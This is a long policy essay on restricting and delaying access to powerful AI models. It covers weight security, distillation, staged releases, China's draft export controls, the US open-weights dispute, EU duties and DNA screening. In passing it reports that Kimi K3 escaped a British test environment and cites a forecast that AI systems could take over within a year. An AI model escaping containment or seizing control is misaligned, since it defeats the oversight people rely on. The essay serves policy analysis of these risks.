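A developer that keeps a model to itself still has to stop others from stealing the file containing its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe 38 ways an attacker might get hold of weights and define five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and most disloyal employees, and the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They thought no company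 could reach the fifth level soon, and that any company trying to reach it would need help from national security agencies.

The basic precautions are to keep fewer copies of a model, give fewer employees access to them, and limit how fast the file can be transferred. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold a model to one megabyte a second, a thief would need 32 days to copy a 2.8-terabyte file, and somebody might notice in that time. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

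Giving vetted outsiders a model's weights is riskier than letting them use the model through a service. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on a public forum, and anyone could download them.

Strict security slows research, since engineers have to ask for permission and work through restricted tools. Its effectiveness is also hard to judge from outside, because a company that has seen no theft may have good defences or may have failed to notice a theft.

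Even perfect security protects a capability only until someone else builds and releases it. For this reason, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI excuses a developer from its security commitment if a better model is already available for download. Open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, so good security can delay wide access by roughly that long, unless the capability depends on a method or an amount of compute that others lack. Securing a model's weights also does little to keep the methods behind it secret.

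### Making distillation harder

A rival who can't steal a model may still distil it. To prevent this, developers look for and close accounts that send unusual numbers of similar questions, and they hide the model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to help spot such accounts, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

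Detection has to be very good to matter. If MiniMax collected as many tokens from Claude as Epoch AI thinks possible, blocking 95% of them would still have left about 5 billion, enough to distil a model like DeepSeek-R1. But a follower has to collect again whenever a better model appears, so better detection might add months to its delay even if it never stops the copying.

Distillation usually breaks a company's terms of use, but an American company can't easily enforce its terms against a competitor in Beijing, so some American politicians want sanctions. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April 2026, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models. The government could then consider putting them on a trade blacklist or using emergency economic powers against them. A parallel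 House committee report recommended that the Commerce Department treat such copying as industrial espionage.

Sanctions would increase the penalty for getting caught, but imposing them requires proof of who ran the accounts, and the accused companies can use intermediaries. These defences also burden honest users. A scientist checking a surprising answer would benefit from seeing the reasoning that the developer has hidden, and a customer in a poor country may find it hard to pass a strict identity check.

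A developer can prevent distillation completely by giving no outsiders access to the model. That also excludes everyone who might use it well, so developers have looked for options between secrecy and general sale.

### Letting selected users in first

Under staged access, vetted users get a capability first, and everyone else gets it later or in a weaker form. The aim is to let defenders use a model before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing is the main example.

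Anthropic later built the two stages into one product line, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for verified organisations. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026 and rated "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of hacking risk. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits the full functions to a small group of testers.

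Staged access is easy to reverse because the company keeps the weights. The American government's order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly this can happen. The Commerce Department had revoked the order by 6 July, according to a Shenzhen trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). While it was in force, the order also shut out many people with harmless or protective uses for the models.

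Staged access gives defenders a head start that lasts until somebody releases a comparable model without such limits. If open-weight models took the usual four to seven months to catch up, they would have matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills between August and November 2026. The delay may be longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. In the meantime, Glasswing found flaws much faster than volunteers could patch them, so defenders used only part of their head start.

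Choosing who gets access is difficult. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the model as much as a bank does, but is less likely to be approved. But approving more users makes leaks and misuse more likely. If 200 organisations each let 50 employees use a restricted model, 10,000 people have access, almost all of whom the developer has never met.

Safeguards on the public version also have to tell good requests from bad ones, which may look identical. For example, a defender and an attacker may both ask whether a program has a flaw. If the model refuses both, defenders lose a useful tool, but if it helps both, the safeguard doesn't stop the attacker. Checking who is asking is a sensible response, though a customer's identity is weak evidence of what its employees will do.

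### Before the weights are public

For an open-weight model, any precaution has to come before release or be part of the model itself.

The developer can start by testing the model for dangerous capabilities. Testing is useful only if somebody is willing to act on a bad result by delaying the release, changing the model or warning the people at risk. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August 2026. That gave those organisations some time to prepare. A test that finds no dangerous capabilities is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because users can make the model more capable later.

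If releasing a model's weights looks too dangerous, the developer can withhold them and sell access as a service. This is the surest precaution for that model, but it doesn't limit access to other developers' models, and users who can't send their data to an outside company can't use the service.

A less drastic option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about dangerous biology. Filtering didn't weaken the models' other abilities, and it withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, far more than earlier safeguards had. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

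These models were small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology in its training data. Hacking ability is also harder to remove than knowledge of pathogens, because attackers rely on the same skills as other programmers. Even after Moonshot's cut, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its score on a hard security test.

Researchers have also tried to build refusals that survive further training. The first results looked promising, but when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues repeated the tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), small changes in how they retrained the models were often enough to defeat the protection. In his July statement, Amodei mentions newer work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training. Such methods aim to confine dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model, which the developer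 can leave out of the public version.

Filtering training data currently has the best evidence, at least for biology. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from training was a good compromise, although no existing method could eliminate the risk. Filtering can at least withhold the ability from people who lack the data, money or skill to train it back in, probably including many of the novices who worry Bostrom.

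### China's draft export controls

Most leading open-weight models come from China, so Chinese rules affect their spread more than any other country's. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue that bans some exports and requires a licence for others. 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces the official announcement, which lists 23 technologies in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

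The proposed bans cover AI that writes malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents for these settings, and models that a company trains on what Chinese law calls core data and then offers as a service. Tools for finding software flaws would need a licence if they passed certain tests, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

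For large models in general, a company would need a licence to export core technology, such as weights, source code or the details of the architecture. This would apply if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

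If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the compute test would catch no models yet. The size test would catch more, because many Chinese models use only a small fraction of their weights for each word and so need little training compute for their size. In October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. A developer could avoid this test by making its next model slightly smaller.

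The ranking test is much vaguer. It covers overall performance, skill at special tasks, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. The ministries do not say which organisations' rankings count, and ChinaTalk points out that a model could qualify by reaching the top ten in a single narrow ranking.

If a model meets one of these tests, its treatment depends on how it leaves the country. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) published in full the commerce ministry's answers explaining this.

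| How foreigners get the restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a local device | Outside the controls |
| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| From a new open release | Automatic licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| On other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

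The ministry says an automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it reports the export. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has never used automatic licences for technology, and that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects open releases to continue under closer government scrutiny. But he thinks the ministries have gained leverage, since they could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release.

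The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the new catalogue is final, anyone exporting a listed technology must register first, even if the export had already begun. The requirement covers sales of the technology, licences for use abroad and deals that put its owner under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a requirement. It also noted that the form has a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

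Registration hasn't stopped large open releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing by 22 October, according to an account run by the state broadcaster and cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. In early November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has well over 2 trillion parameters.

The public could comment until 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson and Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the new entries as a draft, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared since.

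Developers changed their behaviour anyway. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of theirs before release. The proposed ban on AI for malicious code gave them a good reason, since the automatic licences cover only restricted technologies, not banned ones, but the timing doesn't prove that the draft was the cause. Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers can't run themselves, and Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment had already embarrassed Moonshot.

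The draft would do less to limit how many people hold powerful models than headlines about export curbs suggest. The ministry wants to keep the most dangerous hacking tools in China and to know what else is leaving, but it also says it wants to encourage open-source AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a consultant who sees the plan as a sign that Beijing will protect industries in which it holds a growing lead. A rule that protects industrial secrets could still leave the prevention of misuse largely to the companies.

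### The American dispute over open weights

American politicians have mostly argued about whether Americans should use Chinese models. The dispute became urgent after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Chinese models then handled close to 60% of the text on OpenRouter, nearly three times their share in January, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. Within days, reports appeared that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

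Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for more scrutiny of open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that such rules could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). On 24 July, supporters of open weights published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter begins with the history of open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and many American military and research systems. Nvidia, Meta, Google and even OpenAI signed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Three days later it had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026).

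Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In his statement of 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter that open-weight models strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he thought they could be more dangerous than closed models because a developer can't monitor their use or withdraw them.

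Amodei has a strong objection to a ban. It would bind only law-abiding American companies, which are unlikely to be the ones who want to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. He instead proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

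He also rejected two claims he found in the letter, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears that attackers would gain more, because they might quickly make a dangerous virus from common materials, while a defence takes years to distribute. He would let tests settle such questions. But testing a model can show only what the model helps people do, and whether defenders would gain more than attackers also depends on hospitals, factories and governments.

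Amodei admits that mandatory testing would need China's cooperation to work. He thinks cooperation is possible on biological weapons, since China has as much to fear from them as anyone. His proposals would also help Anthropic against Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine them closely but not to think they are wrong.

In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems.

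The investigators found that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used Chinese models, mainly because the models were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Cursor's maker told the committees that it would look into phasing them out. The chairmen concluded that American developers offered no open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. They therefore proposed a national programme to help build one, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

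These recommendations address a different danger from the one discussed here. They might protect government systems from hidden weaknesses and make American companies less dependent on Beijing, but they wouldn't reduce the number of people who can download a powerful model. A successful American programme would increase the supply of such models. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the China committee, also wants the United States to compete in open models rather than retreat from them.

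A law against publishing weights would go further but might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s the American government required licences to export encryption software, and several programmers sued. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. American export rules also generally exempt published information.

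But courts have let the government restrict code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against posting it. Model weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read, so it is less clear than with source code that publishing them communicates an idea. No court seems to have decided the question. A rule about which models federal agencies may buy would raise far fewer legal difficulties than requiring a licence to publish one.

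### European duties for large open models

The European Union regulates open models without banning them. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. The largest Chinese training runs exceed the EU threshold but reach only about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in China's own draft.

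The Act excuses developers of open-source models from part of the paperwork, unless a model poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the Union, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

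The rules bind any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. For open models, however, the rules' effect depends almost entirely on what happens before release. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but that can't remove the copies other people have already downloaded.

A developer that expects a fine may test more carefully, remove an ability from its model or keep the model's weights private. A developer with no customers or offices in Europe has less to fear from a fine. The European Commission's power to fine is new, so there is little evidence on how either kind of developer will respond.

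### Checks outside the model

Some controls still work after a model has spread, because they act on something else that a dangerous project needs. For instance, most people would have to buy DNA to make a virus from its genetic sequence. A careful supplier compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If the order looks suspicious, an expert reviews it before the supplier makes the DNA.

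This screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook. Suppliers can also update it as new dangers appear. Its main weakness is that a buyer needs only one careless supplier. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen their orders voluntarily and have said they make up about 80% of the market. The United States issued rules in 2024 that required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen, but President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025.

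AI may make screening harder because it can design harmful proteins that don't resemble known ones. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening programs had missed many such designs. The researchers had worked with the makers to improve the programs, and the new versions caught most of the designs. This is encouraging, but someone has to keep finding the gaps before an attacker does.

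A related control in China's draft would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous by altering their genes or passing them repeatedly through living hosts. That would limit the spread of practical methods, which a beginner with a chatbot still lacks.

Companies that rent out computing power can check their customers too. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. Such checks could expose a group training a large model. They are much less likely to reveal someone running a downloaded model on a few machines, because the provider usually can't see what the customer is doing and has good privacy reasons not to look.

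Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a target with a flaw, and millions of people have the first two. Outside checks therefore protect better against biological attacks than against cyberattacks, where defenders have to rely mainly on fixing flaws in the targets.

The table compares the measures. Reversibility here means whether the people in charge can change their minds later.

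| Instrument | Route blocked | Who must cooperate | Reversibility | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips and remote computing | Training new frontier models | Chipmaking countries and data-centre owners | Governments can lift or tighten them, but can't recover chips already sold | Chinese training runs are smaller, yet Chinese models trail by only months |
| Security of unreleased weights | Theft | The developer, its staff and its suppliers | The developer can change its precautions, but can't undo a theft | Little is public; LLaMA leaked within about a week |
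| Measures against distillation | Copying through a model's answers | Competing developers and governments | Developers can reopen accounts, but can't take back answers | Copying continued despite detection; the effect on followers' delay is unclear |
| Staged access | Unrestricted use of a hosted model | Every developer with a comparable model | High, while the weights stay private | Defenders found thousands of flaws but were slow to patch them |
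| Withholding weights | Open release | Every developer able to release a comparable model | The developer can publish later, but can't recall published copies | Effective for one model; Alibaba is a recent case |
| Filtering data and durable safeguards | Misuse of downloaded models | Developers of open-weight models | Developers can't update copies that others hold | Good for biology in small models, weaker for hacking |
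| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Turning knowledge into a weapon, or renting machines for a harmful project | Nearly all suppliers | High, because suppliers can update their checks | Improved programs catch most AI-designed proteins in tests; few data on real attackers |

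## Whether to restrict, delay or adapt

Some supporters of these measures want to permanently keep a dangerous capability from most people. Others want to delay its spread, and others expect it to spread anyway and would rather work on defences. The argument's last premise, that limits on access would make grave harm less likely without unacceptable downsides, may hold for one of these aims but not another.

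### The case for lasting denial

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for nonproliferation, a policy of keeping a capability out of most actors' hands over the long term. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues for keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small rogue states. It expects great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. That threat works on a government with a lot to lose, but terrorists are less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists can do. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, despite its limited expertise.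 With help from AI, a similar group might make a contagious pathogen.

In their view, better defences can't solve this, because attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. A new pathogen multiplies while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Power and water companies often leave software flaws unfixed for years, because they can't stop the system for an update or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker who hacked enough home thermostats could switch them on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers.

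Hendrycks and colleagues propose that technology should spread freely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They leave open whether technology that favours attack but can only do local harm should spread freely.

Their policy has three pillars. Compute security means knowing where every advanced AI chip is, through licences, inspections and chips that report their own location. Information security means guarding model weights and research ideas well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the best foreign intelligence services, because stopping those could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. AI safeguards are the refusals, customer checks and government tests that keep terrorists from misusing a model offered as a service. For open-weight models, they propose an international ban on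 releasing any model as good as an expert virologist. They expect rivals to cooperate, since the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction out of self-preservation.

Bostrom considers more drastic remedies because he thinks the usual measures only work against some dangers. Censorship fails once somebody rediscovers the secret, control of materials fails if the ingredients are everywhere, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. That leaves what he calls preventive policing, which means catching almost anyone who starts to prepare a catastrophe. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software checks the recordings and alerts an officer if the wearer does something suspicious. Effective global governance would deal with states that arm against each other or refuse to police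 their own citizens. Bostrom doesn't say that we should build this system, but the tag illustrates how far permanent restrictions might have to go if mass destruction became easy.

### Why denial gets harder every year

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could make attacks of this size much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that nobody can currently stop them reliably. But she rejects the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the only answer.

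Her reason rests on a distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is whichever models are the most advanced at the time. These models stay expensive, so a government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI can watch the few that train them. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities, which get cheaper because of the access effect.

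Toner asks us to imagine that the amount of uranium needed to make a small nuclear bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Monitoring chips also gets harder as training requires fewer of them. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today, and the number needed falls sixfold a year. After two years it takes about 2,800 chips, after four years 77, and after six years two. A government can monitor every building with 100,000 advanced chips. Finding everyone with 77 would mean checking universities and ordinary companies, and finding everyone with two would mean checking people's homes. If the number fell threefold a year,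 it would reach two after about ten years instead of six. If a developer releases the weights, there is no such delay, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticise the nuclear analogy on similar grounds in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military force. It was somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck because the main methods are widely known. Hendrycks and colleagues regard chips as the bottleneck and cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its test results.

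Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different targets. Chips are a bottleneck for anyone who wants to build the world's best model. But unlike enriched uranium, which holds a fixed amount of energy per kilogram, the same chip can do more each year as methods improve. Toner therefore thinks export controls could limit how many players train frontier models but are useless for stopping somebody who wants to run eight chips in a basement.

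Permanently denying access to an ability would be more realistic if developers could separate it from a model's other abilities, and the proposed ban on expert virologist models comes closest to targeting such an ability. Most users would hardly notice if a model knew nothing about altering viruses, and filtering training data has worked fairly well for biology in small models. But the ban would still need every capable developer to comply, and training the missing skill back in should become cheaper. Even here, it is safer to expect a ban to delay access for years than to prevent it permanently.

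Part of the dispute is over what "nonproliferation" means. Toner often finds that people who call for it only want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. She suspects some of them mainly fear losing control of AI, and talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, do seem to want nonproliferation as a lasting policy.

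### Using the time before a capability spreads

Many defenders of open models argue only that permanently denying people access to powerful AI would be oppressive and wouldn't work. Toner objects that this doesn't reduce the danger. She proposes using the "adaptation buffer" to prepare. This is the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available, when people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

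There are two ways to lengthen the time between the first warning of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability. Developers and governments can delay wide availability, for example by keeping new frontier models private for a while. Researchers can give earlier warning by forecasting capabilities or running trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Suppose the buffer lasts B months and defenders need D months from the first warning to finish a defence. If D is larger than B, society is exposed for D − B months. Each extra month of delay then removes one month of exposure, but only if somebody is working on the defence. Otherwise, the exposure starts later and lasts as long as before.

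Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the hacking skills of frontier models. The time available to prepare can be slightly longer, because developers see a capability before anyone else. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Glasswing's partners got access in April, so they could have had about two more months to prepare if they had known earlier.

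The table sets that buffer against the time some defences have taken or would take.

| Defence | Time | Does it fit into four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies fix flaws in their own code | Three weeks for more than 2,100 flaws | Yes |
| Hospitals install a patch that already exists | Two months was too short for many in 2017 | Usually, if managers act |
| Volunteers fix flaws in open-source software | 12% of reported flaws, seven months into Glasswing | Mostly no |
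| Companies develop a vaccine and get it approved | 11 months in 2020 | No |
| Health services vaccinate half the world | About another year | No |
| Power companies replace burnt-out transformers | Up to several years | No |
| The American government replaces its encryption | 13 years under a 2022 plan | No |

Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt at least 80 of the 236 trusts in England's National Health Service. The trusts had received warnings. Four months would have been enough time to install the patch, but extra time doesn't help a hospital whose managers ignore the warning or whose old machines can't run the update.

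The vaccine figures are too optimistic for this purpose. When the 11 months began, companies already had the virus's genetic sequence and years of earlier research. If they were warned only that AI can help people make pathogens, they wouldn't know which pathogen to target. The range of four to seven months comes from tests of hacking and may not hold for biology. A short buffer does leave time for preparation that works against many diseases, such as buying masks or improving the checks on DNA orders. Toner also suggests broad antiviral drugs and better disease monitoring, which would probably take longer.

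Delaying the release of models may help least with encryption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that America's National Security Agency called in early December 2026 for immediate work to upgrade encryption standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The government's 2022 upgrade plan, which runs to 2035, was designed for a different threat, future quantum computers. If the new disclosures mean that AI can weaken encryption now in use, holding models back for a few months would cover very little of the time needed to replace it.

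A three-month delay in release suits software whose owner can send out updates, but it is much too short for most defences that have to be built or given to millions of people. Early warning helps these slower defences more than delay does, because a good forecast could give people several years to prepare instead of three extra months.

Forecasts can be wrong. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer for one danger had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known pathogens. But the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear benefit to novices. Masks and disease monitoring are also useful in natural epidemics, so they wouldn't be wasted if the alarm about AI proved false. Rebuilding a power grid's software for a threat that never comes would be a more expensive mistake.

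Toner admits that her strategy might fail. Somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She would also be pessimistic if several new threats appeared within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Some researchers now expect AI to advance at least that fast. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. This is one person's forecast, and an extreme one. If he is right, few of the slower defences would be ready, and most of them wouldn't help against a takeover.

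### When a government's response is extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan also prefer adaptation, which they call resilience. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to expected harm without evidence that the harm has happened, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. They think the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

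By these tests, the American order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was well towards the extraordinary end. It restricted a company and its foreign users instead of attackers, and Congress didn't vote on it. A law that required a licence to publish weights would go through Congress, but it would still be extraordinary by the other two tests. A duty to screen DNA orders would also burden companies that have done nothing wrong, though it would restrict much less of what people can publish or study. The tests don't measure how large the danger is, so a policy that is extraordinary by all three could still be right.

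Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions would keep growing. If the first limits gain only a few months, officials will want to control open-weight models, then access through services, and then perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. They also point out that AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so governments could end up with a permanent say in what people build and publish.

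American politicians have tried to impose such limits before. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to spread any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government eventually dropped its limits on encryption software, which became the basis of online banking and shopping.

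The encryption case helps defenders of open models less than it seems to, because encryption mostly protects people and so should have spread freely under Hendrycks and colleagues' own rule. The bomb-making law is a closer parallel. Following it would mean punishing people who mean harm instead of everyone who shares information. That approach is sensible for ordinary crimes, but it offers little protection from a catastrophe, because punishment comes afterwards and some attackers don't expect to survive.

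The strongest part of the case for resilience is the history of computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders used them too and had deeper access to their own systems, and software became safer. Still, in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could knock the largest shopping sites offline, and Kapoor and Narayanan think government help might have reduced the damage.

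But the fuzzer's history is reassuring only if people can fix the flaws that are found, and AI has found flaws in open-source software much faster than volunteers have fixed them. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition either, and want investment in defence for schools, hospitals and power grids. They say governments haven't provided it because resilience needs legislators, agencies and many local organisations to act, whereas a president can restrict a company with one signature.

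This is a serious weakness, because a plan gives no protection unless people carry it out. Nonproliferation has a different weakness, which is that a single breakthrough that makes training much cheaper would cause it to fail everywhere at once. The damage would be greater if people had relied on nonproliferation and neglected their defences.

### Where defences may come too late

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that some fields favour attack so strongly that resilience can't catch up. Biology is the main candidate. A software company can fix a flaw for most of its users overnight, but no one can update people's immune systems that quickly.

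Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new biological capability is about to become widely available, that good defences will take five years, and that each month of exposure carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. Preventing the capability from spreading for the first of those years would cut the risk to 38%, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the danger. If there were no delay, but strict checks on DNA orders and laboratory materials stopped four out of five attempts, the monthly chance would fall to 0.2% and the total risk to about 11%.

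Real checks may not work nearly this well, since a buyer needs only one careless supplier. But Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a pathogen attack takes more than information. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can act on each of these without controlling AI. Such checks can stay in force after the AI capability becomes cheap.

An advantage for attackers doesn't by itself justify lasting control of AI. There is more reason to deny access in fields where defences are slow, but the denial lasts no longer there than in other fields. The strongest case is for a limited delay of the most dangerous biological abilities, together with checks on the physical steps involved.

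### Power in the hands that keep access

Limits on access also give an advantage to whoever still has it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, the people who controlled the best systems could rule without their cooperation. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want frontier AI to stay available to many parties.

This argument only partly supports open weights, though people often use it to defend them. A model that trails the frontier by some months and runs on a few rented machines is a weak counterweight to a government or company with hundreds of thousands of chips and a better model. Several independent developers could sell frontier access widely while keeping their weights private, which would meet much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern. But people who need protection from a government can't count on access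 that the government can end, while a downloaded copy gives them a minimum level of access that nobody can take away.

How much power a restriction concentrates depends on what it covers. A company gains little control over everybody else by having the only AI that can answer questions about altering viruses, but it could gain a great deal by having the only AI that can do most research and office work. This is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow, and a stronger objection to licences for whole models than to a ban on releasing one biological skill.

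Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to avoid the problem by proposing defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The proposal resembles Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones, but Buterin also wants the protection to work without anyone in charge. Air filters and secure software meet this condition, but a worldwide surveillance system doesn't, even if it stops many attacks. He thinks free communities do best where defence is easy, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

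Anyone can start on d/acc without asking permission, and it leaves nobody with special powers. But it depends on defences being ready in time, and Buterin doesn't assume that they will be. In a follow-up in January 2025 he suggested, as a last resort, building AI hardware so that the world could cut its available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large machines would need regular approval from several international bodies, and each approval would cover either all the machines or none, so nobody could switch off a rival's and keep their own running. Getting every chipmaker and major power to agree to this would be very hard, but few other proposals for control deal with the abuse of power so directly.

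### Slowing the frontier

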